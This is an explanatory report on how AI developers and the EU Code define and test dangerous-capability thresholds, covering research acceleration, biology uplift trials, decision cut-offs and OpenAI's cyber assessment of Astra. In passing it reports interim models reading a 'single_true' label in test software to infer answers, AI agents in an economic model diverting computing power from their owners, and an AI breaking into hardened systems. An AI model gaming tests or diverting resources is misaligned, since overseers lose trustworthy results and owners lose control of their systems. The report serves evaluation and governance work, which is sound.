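OpenAI's cyber levels are easier to test, because testers can run the model on real software or simulated networks and see whether it breaks in. The disputes are about what words such as "many" and "hardened" mean. Paraphrasing a definition can also change the threshold. The framework's definition of Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" in critical systems, without human intervention. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached this level, it described a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding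 each step". OpenAI evidently meant the same thing by both, but an assessor applying the framework could reasonably ask for more evidence than one who had read only the announcement.

OpenAI may soon replace this wording. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company began revising the framework in August, after deciding that it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The article also reports that outside organisations would take part in the revision.

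Google DeepMind defines its level in terms of additional harm, which keeps it closest to the underlying risk. This makes the purpose of the threshold clear, but assessors must estimate harm as well as ability. The framework also provides for early-warning tests, each with a score that triggers an alert before a model reaches the level. Assessors will usually agree on whether a model has reached a given score, even when they disagree about the level that score represents.

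Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It accepts that its wording leaves room for dispute, because one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Arguments suit dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, but someone has to judge whether they are adequate. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer third parties to do this.

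### A numerical threshold that assessors still disputed

The automated-research threshold has the most precise definition in Anthropic's policy. It is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles, which Anthropic defines as two years of progress at the baseline rate happening in one year. If training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold. A doubled rate would then mean a gain of about 81-fold rather than 18-fold, because yearly gains multiply.

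Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it observed without such help over at least three generations of models. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed and AI kept it steady, AI would have doubled the expected rate without beating the historical one, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would speed progress up further.

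An earlier version of this definition did not specify what had to double, and Anthropic acknowledged that readers could have taken it to mean its researchers' productivity instead of the pace of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how far apart the two meanings are. Part of AI progress comes from adding computing power, so to double the overall pace, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their own work has a limited effect. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four- to ninefold. After adjusting for easy discoveries running out, Cotra estimated about tenfold, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. If that is even roughly right,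 doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of doubling the pace of progress.

Even with the definition settled, people disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR thought the July models might already have crossed it and calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from figures in Anthropic's private report. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". In early November Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private data, concluded from its public findings on progress up to October that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

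On November 10 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. In a document dated a day earlier, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not, though it called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because the document concerned one model and the filing concerned where Anthropic expected its research to go.

The definition allows this because Anthropic can either "observe or expect" the doubling. That is sensible for a danger that could arrive quickly, since a trend becomes clear in the data only after the research that produced it is over. But assessors who agree about every past measurement can still disagree about the threshold because their forecasts differ. Outsiders have little evidence for judging those forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports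 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

OpenAI handles the same problem by giving its Critical level for AI self-improvement two alternative conditions. The early one is a research agent better than any human scientist. The late one is a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. Assessors with access to the company's records would probably agree on whether the late condition had been met, but by the time it was, the company would have been past the threshold for months. The early condition could give useful warning, but assessors would argue about what counts as superhuman.

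When assessors cannot agree whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can act as if it has. Anthropic partly did this in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the model had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It admitted that reaching that decision took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

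### Tiers and acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice separates a model's level of ability from the decision about whether its risk is acceptable. Companies that sign must define capability tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They may also include in these tiers estimates of risk or a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. For any other systemic risk they identify, they may use a different kind of criterion if tiers do not suit it.

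The company must then explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and justify that method. It must allow a safety margin for errors in its assessments and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If it judges the risks unacceptable, it must reduce them before proceeding with development, release or use.

In the invented example, a sixfold increase in attackers' success would mark a tier. The acceptance criterion would be that the model, with safeguards in place, adds no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk. A model that increased attackers' success 11-fold would be past the tier but still acceptable if the developer could show that its safeguards denied help to more than half of all attempts, by enough to cover the margin.

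The Code sets none of these numbers, so a company could meet the formal requirements with very lenient tiers. The main protection against this is that companies must justify their choices and give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, which can challenge them. The office could first check whether the tiers are measurable, as the Code requires. A phrase like "significantly help" doesn't seem to meet that requirement unless the company also states what test result would count as significant. The requirement to judge overall risk is harder to meet, since there is no agreed way to add up such different dangers.

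### Absolute or marginal risk

A developer also has to decide whether its limit applies to marginal risk or to absolute risk, which counts everything the model enables, even if competitors' models enable it too.

Suppose, in the invented example, that three companies release models to everyone without safeguards, and attackers always use the strongest one available.

| Model | Multiplies success by | Marginal risk, per million a year | Absolute risk, per million a year |
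|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's | 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Company B's | 10 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Company C's | 14 | 800 | 2,600 |

Each company stays within a limit of 1,000 in a million if it counts marginal risk, yet the public faces an added risk 2.6 times that limit. Counting absolute risk would have stopped companies B and C. But if company B alone held back, attackers would still have company A's model, and B's customers would lose a better one.

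A baseline fixed to a date stays the same as competitors advance, but it gets harder to test against every year. OpenAI, for example, has a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons and a 2024 baseline for its researchers' productivity. To measure uplift over 2021 tools, testers need a comparison group that uses no newer AI, not even the AI answers now built into search engines.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks is ambiguous because it lacks a date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, which could mean those that existed in April 2025, when OpenAI published the wording, or those that exist on the day of the test. The threshold stays fixed under the first reading. Under the second, a competitor's model may already have removed the bottlenecks, in which case a new model of equal ability would not reach the threshold. OpenAI could resolve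 the ambiguity by adding a date.

A developer can use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and consider marginal risk separately when deciding what to do next. Anthropic has adopted something close to this. In its risk reports, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If the risk from such models across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. When that argument plays a major role, the report needs explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint board members, as well as approval from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

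## Weighing the cost of a false alarm against the cost of a miss

A developer can rarely be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it has to decide how probable a crossing must be before strict safeguards are required. That probability depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do, and it is often far below 50%.

### The cut-off rule

Doctors face the same problem when a patient may have a disease. In the 1970s the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) goes through the derivation, which also works for AI models.

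Let *p* be the probability that a model is past the threshold. If the developer keeps ordinary safeguards, it risks a miss, at an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. If it adds strict ones, it risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. Strict safeguards are cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The cut-off is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Only the ratio matters, so a developer that cannot quantify the harm from either error can still use the rule if it is willing to estimate that a miss would be, for example, about a hundred times as bad.

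Machine-learning engineers use the same formula to set the cut-offs of classifiers. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that acting as if the less likely possibility were true can be the best choice. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Standard software uses a cut-off of 50% by default, so engineers have to set any other cut-off themselves. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the popular programming library scikit-learn, warns that this default is probably wrong for a lender that loses five times as much by accepting a bad borrower as by refusing a good one. Under the formula, that lender should refuse anyone whose chance of defaulting is above about 17%.

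Elkan also warns that it is easy to measure costs from different baselines when listing them. C_miss is the extra harm a dangerous model does under ordinary safeguards instead of strict ones, minus the disruption the strict ones would have caused. If strict safeguards would stop only half of the attacks, a developer that counts the damage from all of them will set its cut-off about twice as strictly as it should.

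### An invented example

Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost $50 million in delays and lost business, and that a miss costs $5 billion on average. That average could come from a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster and a 99% chance that nothing happens. The cut-off is 50 / 5,050, or about 1%.

Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is past the threshold. The developer's test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe, and the test would pass 10 of the dangerous ones and 630 of the safe ones. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 10 in 640, or 1.6%. That is above the cut-off, so the developer should use strict safeguards even though the test did not flag the model.

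If a false alarm costs $500 million instead, the cut-off rises to about 9%, and the same clean result is enough to clear the model. A flagged model would still get strict safeguards, because its 25% chance of being dangerous is above the cut-off.

Both cut-offs can apply to the same model if safeguards cost $50 million and holding the model back costs $500 million. At 1.6%, the developer should add the safeguards and release the model. Once the safeguards were working, holding the model back would avert less harm, so the cut-off for doing so would rise above 9%.

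The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the developer had started from 5%, the clean result would have left a 0.7% chance of danger, low enough to clear the model at either cost. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with Bayesian methods, which combine a starting probability with new evidence. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the starting probability as information from before the study. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) endorses this framing over the usual one of subjective belief. An AI developer could base its starting probability on how close its previous model came to the threshold, and should write it down before seeing the new results.

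### Trading one error for the other

Most tests produce a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff at which to raise the alarm. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dangerous models caught against the share of safe models flagged, for every possible cutoff. The curve runs from flagging every model, which avoids all misses, to flagging none, which avoids all false alarms.

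The table continues the invented example, with a 10% starting probability and a miss that costs $5 billion. It assumes that safe models' scores follow one bell curve and dangerous models' scores follow another. The last two columns give the expected cost per model if the developer acts on the current test's result.

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged, current test | Safe models flagged, better test | Cost if a false alarm is $50 million | Cost if a false alarm is $500 million |
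|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 2% | $155 million | $195 million |
| 90% | 30% | 10% | $64 million | $185 million |
| 95% | 44% | 18% | $45 million | $221 million |
| 99% | 70% | 41% | $36 million | $319 million |
| 100% (flag every model) | 100% | 100% | $45 million | $450 million |

When a false alarm costs $50 million, following the test at its original setting is worse than ignoring it and putting strict safeguards on every model. The developer does better by lowering the score that triggers an alarm until the test catches 99% of dangerous models. The test will then flag most safe models too, but a model that passes has only a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to release it without the strict safeguards. When a false alarm costs $500 million, the original setting is the cheapest of those shown.

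Changing the alarm score reduces one error only by increasing the other, whereas a better test can reduce both. When set to catch 90% of dangerous models, the better test flags 10% of safe ones instead of 30%. If the developer instead set it to catch 95% of dangerous models, it would miss half as many as before and still raise fewer false alarms.

A small test can provide as much evidence as a much larger one if it distinguishes well between safe and unsafe models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a team of expert attackers whose campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed benchmark where an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe one to 1 in 2,000. But if the attackers succeed equally often against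 safe and unsafe models, a failed campaign is no evidence of safety, however high their success rate.

Kaur also uses the cut-off rule to work out how large a benchmark must be. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 100 and a safe one to 1 in 200, the developer needs 915 harmless answers in a row to justify release. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000 and the safe rate is still half that, the developer needs about 92,000. A developer worried about rare behaviour therefore can't rely on a benchmark run with no harmful answers, and needs other kinds of evidence.

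### Is drug approval too strict?

American drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that figure should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases. In their analysis, approving an ineffective drug with side effects corresponds to a miss, and rejecting an effective drug corresponds to a false alarm.

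For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best error rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is below the usual standard, so that standard was too lax.

In an earlier version, also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) scored each disease from 0 to 1, based on the deaths and disability it caused per patient. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07. Under the cut-off rule, these scores mean that a regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer if it has more than about a 9% chance of working, but should require about a 58% chance for prostate cancer.

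They also counted the harm from the trial itself. Each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone who needs it, so a deadlier disease can justify a smaller trial. The best size was 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

Montazerhodjat and Lo then worked backwards from the 2.5% standard to find the kind of disease it would suit. For typical trial designs, the disease would score only 0.02 to 0.04 and affect about 15,000 to 25,000 Americans. Outsiders could work backwards from an AI developer's decisions in the same way. If a company keeps ordinary safeguards on a model that it thinks has a 5% chance of being past the threshold, it is implicitly treating a miss as less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

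The results depend heavily on the inputs. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that every drug had a 50% chance of working and that all had equally bad side effects. When they raised that chance to 60% for pancreatic cancer drugs, the best error rate rose from 27.9% to 51.2%. They could also draw on national statistics for death and disability, whereas an AI developer has no comparable data on the harm a miss would cause.

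### When the possible loss is enormous

If a miss costs $5 trillion, the cut-off in the invented example falls to 0.001%. To get below it, the developer would have to divide the odds of danger by about 11,000, and a clean result from the original test divides them by only seven. Five clean results would be enough if the tests' errors were unrelated, but tests of the same model usually share blind spots.

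Some people would count human extinction as an infinite loss. In that case the cut-off is zero, and the rule calls for the strictest measures on every model, whatever the evidence. The rule also cannot compare options, because releasing a model, delaying it and leaving the field to a less careful competitor all carry some chance of extinction, and so all have an infinite expected cost.

A developer can avoid this by putting a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe, as safety engineers do, and using the cut-off rule only to choose among options that respect the limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) similarly models an AI company that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling, in a scenario built on forecasters' judgements. Going at full speed gives a 75% chance of catastrophe. One slower policy cuts this to 8%, even if safety research is only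 just productive enough for the policy to work, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. Gan reports the risk and the loss separately, without converting the risk into money, so readers can judge whether the exchange is a good one.

### Who pays for each error

The cut-off rule counts all costs, regardless of who pays them. A developer bears much of the cost of a delay, but most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. Suppose the developer pays the full $50 million for a false alarm but would lose only $100 million of the $5 billion from a miss, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it counted only its own losses, its cut-off would be 33% instead of 1%. It would then release a flagged model with ordinary safeguards, because the model's 25% chance of being dangerous would be below the cut-off.

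Some developers allow themselves to make this kind of judgement. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), xAI's framework allows that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. That can be a correct use of the rule, but outsiders can check it only if the company publishes the losses it assumed from a false alarm and from a miss, and who would bear them.

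*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing power from the work their owners want, which raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Each investor treats that risk as fixed, so together they can build too much AI. In an example with two industries, they can also build too little, because more AI in one industry makes the other's product scarcer and more valuable, and the agents there then do more useful work. A small charge on AI capacity in one of these industries raises overall welfare, while a charge on capacity in the other lowers it. A gap between private and public costs therefore doesn't by itself show that a stricter rule would help.

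Regulators who set AI thresholds may accept too many false alarms because the harm from a miss is easier to see. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market foundation, argues that the FDA has this reason to delay new drugs. Newspapers can name the victims of a harmful drug, but people who die because a good one came too late lie in an "invisible graveyard".

People can also disagree about the costs without being biased. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the formula for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A patient who minds them twice as much should accept treatment only at twice the probability of disease. They also report that few doctors use the original rule, because its cut-offs often look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation they discuss is that people do not choose by minimising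 expected cost. A developer that adopts the rule should expect its staff to resist some of the cut-offs it produces.

### The value of waiting

A developer can also put off the decision and gather more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two cut-offs. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where the result could change the decision. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off and give it above the upper one.

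If the invented test costs nothing and keeps its original alarm score, it is worth running when the starting probability is within these ranges:

| Cost of a false alarm | Keep ordinary safeguards without testing | Test first | Add strict safeguards without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Below 0.3% | 0.3% to 6.5% | Above 6.5% |
| $500 million | Below 3% | 3% to 41% | Above 41% |

A developer that starts at 10% and faces a $50 million false alarm should therefore add the safeguards straight away. If a false alarm costs $500 million, the cheapest choice without the test is strict safeguards on every model, at an expected cost of $450 million. The test lowers the expected cost to $185 million, so if each week of delay costs $20 million, the developer can afford to wait 13 weeks for the result.

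It also matters whether the developer can reverse its choice. It can release a withheld model later, but it can't recall published weights. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study technologies that nobody can scale back once they have spread. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be dangerous. They conclude that a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows or wants gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the company can scale up and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

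In climate policy, irreversibility can be a reason not to wait. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example where waiting to learn more means continuing to emit carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. Acting immediately can be better, especially if evidence arrives slowly and tipping points come fast. The AI equivalent of waiting is leaving a possibly dangerous model on general release while tests continue. The value of information is therefore a good reason to hold back or restrict a model during testing, but a poor reason to postpone safeguards.

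A developer cannot get some evidence just by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish what people learn as time passes from what they learn by using a technology more widely. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly argues that by piloting AI, a business learns things about its own operations that it would not learn by waiting, without committing to a full rollout. A model's developer can learn from a small release in the same way, as long as the worst that a small group of users could do with the model is tolerable.

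A delay also helps only if protection improves in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, safety research must make the final model 57 times less hazardous to meet the ceiling. At the assumed pace, that takes at least 17 months even with all computing power devoted to it, and all development must finish within 30 months. At half that pace, the research would take about 34 months and miss the deadline. Models already in use would still pose a risk during any pause.

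### The precautionary argument

People who favour precaution would not make safeguards depend on numbers this uncertain. When the harm could be severe and irreversible, they would have the developer keep strict safeguards until it can show that they are unnecessary, since it can lift needless safeguards later but cannot undo a pandemic. They also have good arguments against the cut-off rule, because a small change in the starting probability can reverse the decision and the company supplying the numbers gains from a lenient answer.

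The usual objection to precaution is that delay can also kill people, an argument FEE makes about drugs. A model that a developer holds back might have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, or helped a hospital fix its software before attackers got in. If precaution means avoiding any action that might kill people, it can rule out both releasing the model and delaying it.

Developers can also apply the cut-off rule to lives instead of dollars. If a miss would cause 10,000 deaths on average and a needless delay would cause 20, the developer should delay once the chance of danger passes 0.2%. If the delay would cause 2,000 deaths, the cut-off is about 17%. The argument that delay also causes deaths is therefore strong only when the model would save many lives soon and people couldn't get most of that benefit from existing models. It is also weak against safeguards that leave medical researchers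 and defenders with access, which are the easiest precautions to justify. The hardest to justify is indefinitely withholding a model with important medical uses.

No developer can completely rule out a dangerous ability. A company that takes precautions because it "cannot rule out" one, as OpenAI did in August 2026, should therefore say in advance how low the probability must be for it to consider the ability ruled out.

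## Measuring a model against the threshold and leaving a margin

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers usually start with quick, cheap tests and move on to slower ones if the answer is still unclear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made this order a rule by requiring a full assessment only if a model was well ahead of the last one Anthropic had fully tested, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up since then. "Well ahead" meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to finish the full assessment within about a month.

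| Kind of test | What a strong result shows | What a weak result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Quick automated tests, such as exam questions | The model has relevant knowledge, though people may not be able to do harm with it | The model probably lacks the knowledge, if testers tried hard to draw it out |
| Private tests built on unpublished problems | The model can handle problems it has not seen before | The model lacks the skill those problems need, which may not be the one attackers need |
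| Expert assessment on realistic targets | The model can do something close to the dangerous task | The model failed with those targets, tools and time limits |
| Trials with people | The model changes what people can achieve | The model made little difference to those people, or the trial was too small to detect one |

### Quick tests and private tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from four question sets that the company uses to judge whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Most of the questions are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. For each set, OpenAI chose a threshold score based on how well human experts do, and it treats a model score above that threshold as a sign of High ability.

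| Test | Score that suggests High ability | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, and the raw score doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance. On the multiple-choice test, Astra is well below the mark if refusals count as wrong and well above it if they count as right. Its real ability is somewhere in between. OpenAI used the higher figures, which put Astra above the mark on three of the four tests, and treated the model as High as a precaution. It added that laboratory trials might still change that conclusion.

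The caution is reasonable, because a model that can answer an expert's question may still be unable to get a novice through an experiment. The novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognize a bad answer and then do the work by hand. A strong score on an easy test therefore doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would. Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its refusals. They had to test versions without refusal training and consider what an attacker could gain from better tools, expert prompting and further training. OpenAI tries several elicitation methods but describes its results as a "lower bound" on what a model can do.

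Tests can also become too easy to tell strong models apart. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to two of its four biology question sets, and is considering dropping them. For the Critical level in biology, where a model could help an expert create a new threat, it has moved to private tests built on laboratory measurements. In one, the model is given about half of the measurements for variants of a human protein and has to predict the rest. The data for three of the four tests are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Astra scored below the chosen mark on all four tests. These marks are uncertain, though. OpenAI set three of them with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult.

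One of the tests OpenAI retired shows how a private test can go wrong. Testers gave the model five candidate proteins, only one of which worked, without saying how many did. Astra scored 0%. A random pick would presumably have scored about 20%, so the result may reflect how the model answered more than its ability to identify the working protein. OpenAI also found that some interim versions of its models had inferred the number of correct answers from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true".

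### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic's models score too high on quick biology tests for the company to rule out danger, a position it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Trials with people should show whether the models are dangerous, since they measure uplift directly.

Anthropic does not name the long laboratory trial it supported, but it was probably the one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) described six days before Anthropic's statement. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also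 use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people finished for the comparison to be very informative. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. That would rule out the sixfold increase in the earlier hypothetical example, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025, but not a doubling.

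Other measures favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They afterwards devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, which estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A reader could fairly conclude either that AI does not get novices to the end, or that it helps at nearly every stage and a longer trial would have shown it.

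In a post published by METR (2026), one of the organisers describes the lessons of the trial. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and setting up a trial of this kind took four people more than a year. The organiser accepts that developers can't do this for every release, and suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests predict anything. That works only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release when a trial reveals a problem, so it doesn't help with a model whose weights are already public.

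The trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong materials and method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. Since bad advice was part of the problem, newer models could help novices considerably more than the trial found. Better models might have made little difference if a lack of manual skill had been the only obstacle.

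Trials on computer-based work have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes this as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also cites two older studies, by OpenAI and RAND, in which AI made no statistically significant difference to plans for biological attacks. A developer's choice of trial therefore depends on which obstacle it thinks stops attackers. If that obstacle is laboratory skill, a trial of planning could wrongly alarm or reassure the developer.

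Some developers now run much smaller trials before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used a competitor's model, Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which is more than the trial can support. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial could not measure uplift over ordinary tools. The groups were also small. With two of ten Kimi users scoring above zero, the true share of novices who would do so could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The trial is better suited to assessing marginal risk, and it gives weak evidence that Beam adds nothing to what Kimi K3 already offers.

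METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a similar comparison for AI research. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, but a developer could use the design to find out fairly quickly how much a new model differs in capability from one it has already assessed.

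Even with a clear result, the developer would still have to work out what it means for the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because laboratory skill is one obstacle among several. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together once they had seen the trial's actual results and one another's estimates. So an ambiguous trial can still narrow a disagreement, even if it doesn't show which side of a threshold a model is on.

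*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, argues that uplift trials are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests on the model itself. That seems right for individual releases. But tests on the model can no longer show that it is safe, so for now developers have to choose safeguards for biology without a decisive test of either kind.

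### How OpenAI assessed Astra

Cybersecurity is easier to test, because a model can attack real software inside a sealed environment and testers can see whether it gets in. OpenAI concluded that Astra was past the Critical threshold 25 days after it began to suspect so.

OpenAI based its first announcement, in early August 2026, on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. Without waiting for proof, it tightened security around the model, began monitoring the model's actions in training and testing, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

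Astra then got a perfect score on a public benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was wary of the result because the flaws were old enough that they could have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to succeed. Testers call this problem contamination, and it can make a model look more capable than it is. The perfect score also meant that the benchmark couldn't measure how far Astra's ability extended beyond its hardest tasks.

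The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less computation. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported, so it could not have memorized them.

OpenAI's security experts next gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack, and told it to break in. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to try again on the public version, which took another 12 hours. It gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. Automated scoring would probably have counted the first browser attack as a success, without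 a second attempt.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

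The first condition for Critical ability requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. Two successes against targets that OpenAI chose, and none against those that Irregular considered fully hardened, might not satisfy a strict assessor. The two organisations may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI's decision still looks right, because these results are all lower bounds and they improved sharply from one model to the next. It was also much easier to defend than any decision in biology, since a working attack on a real browser is direct evidence of the ability.

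### How much margin to leave

A developer needs time between the first warning and the arrival of a dangerous model, because it has to finish testing and prepare safeguards while its models keep improving. Suppose ability doubles every *D* months, and testing and preparation take *L* months. By the time the developer is ready, ability will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). To be ready in time, it must act when ability reaches this fraction of the dangerous level:

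2^(−*L*/*D*)

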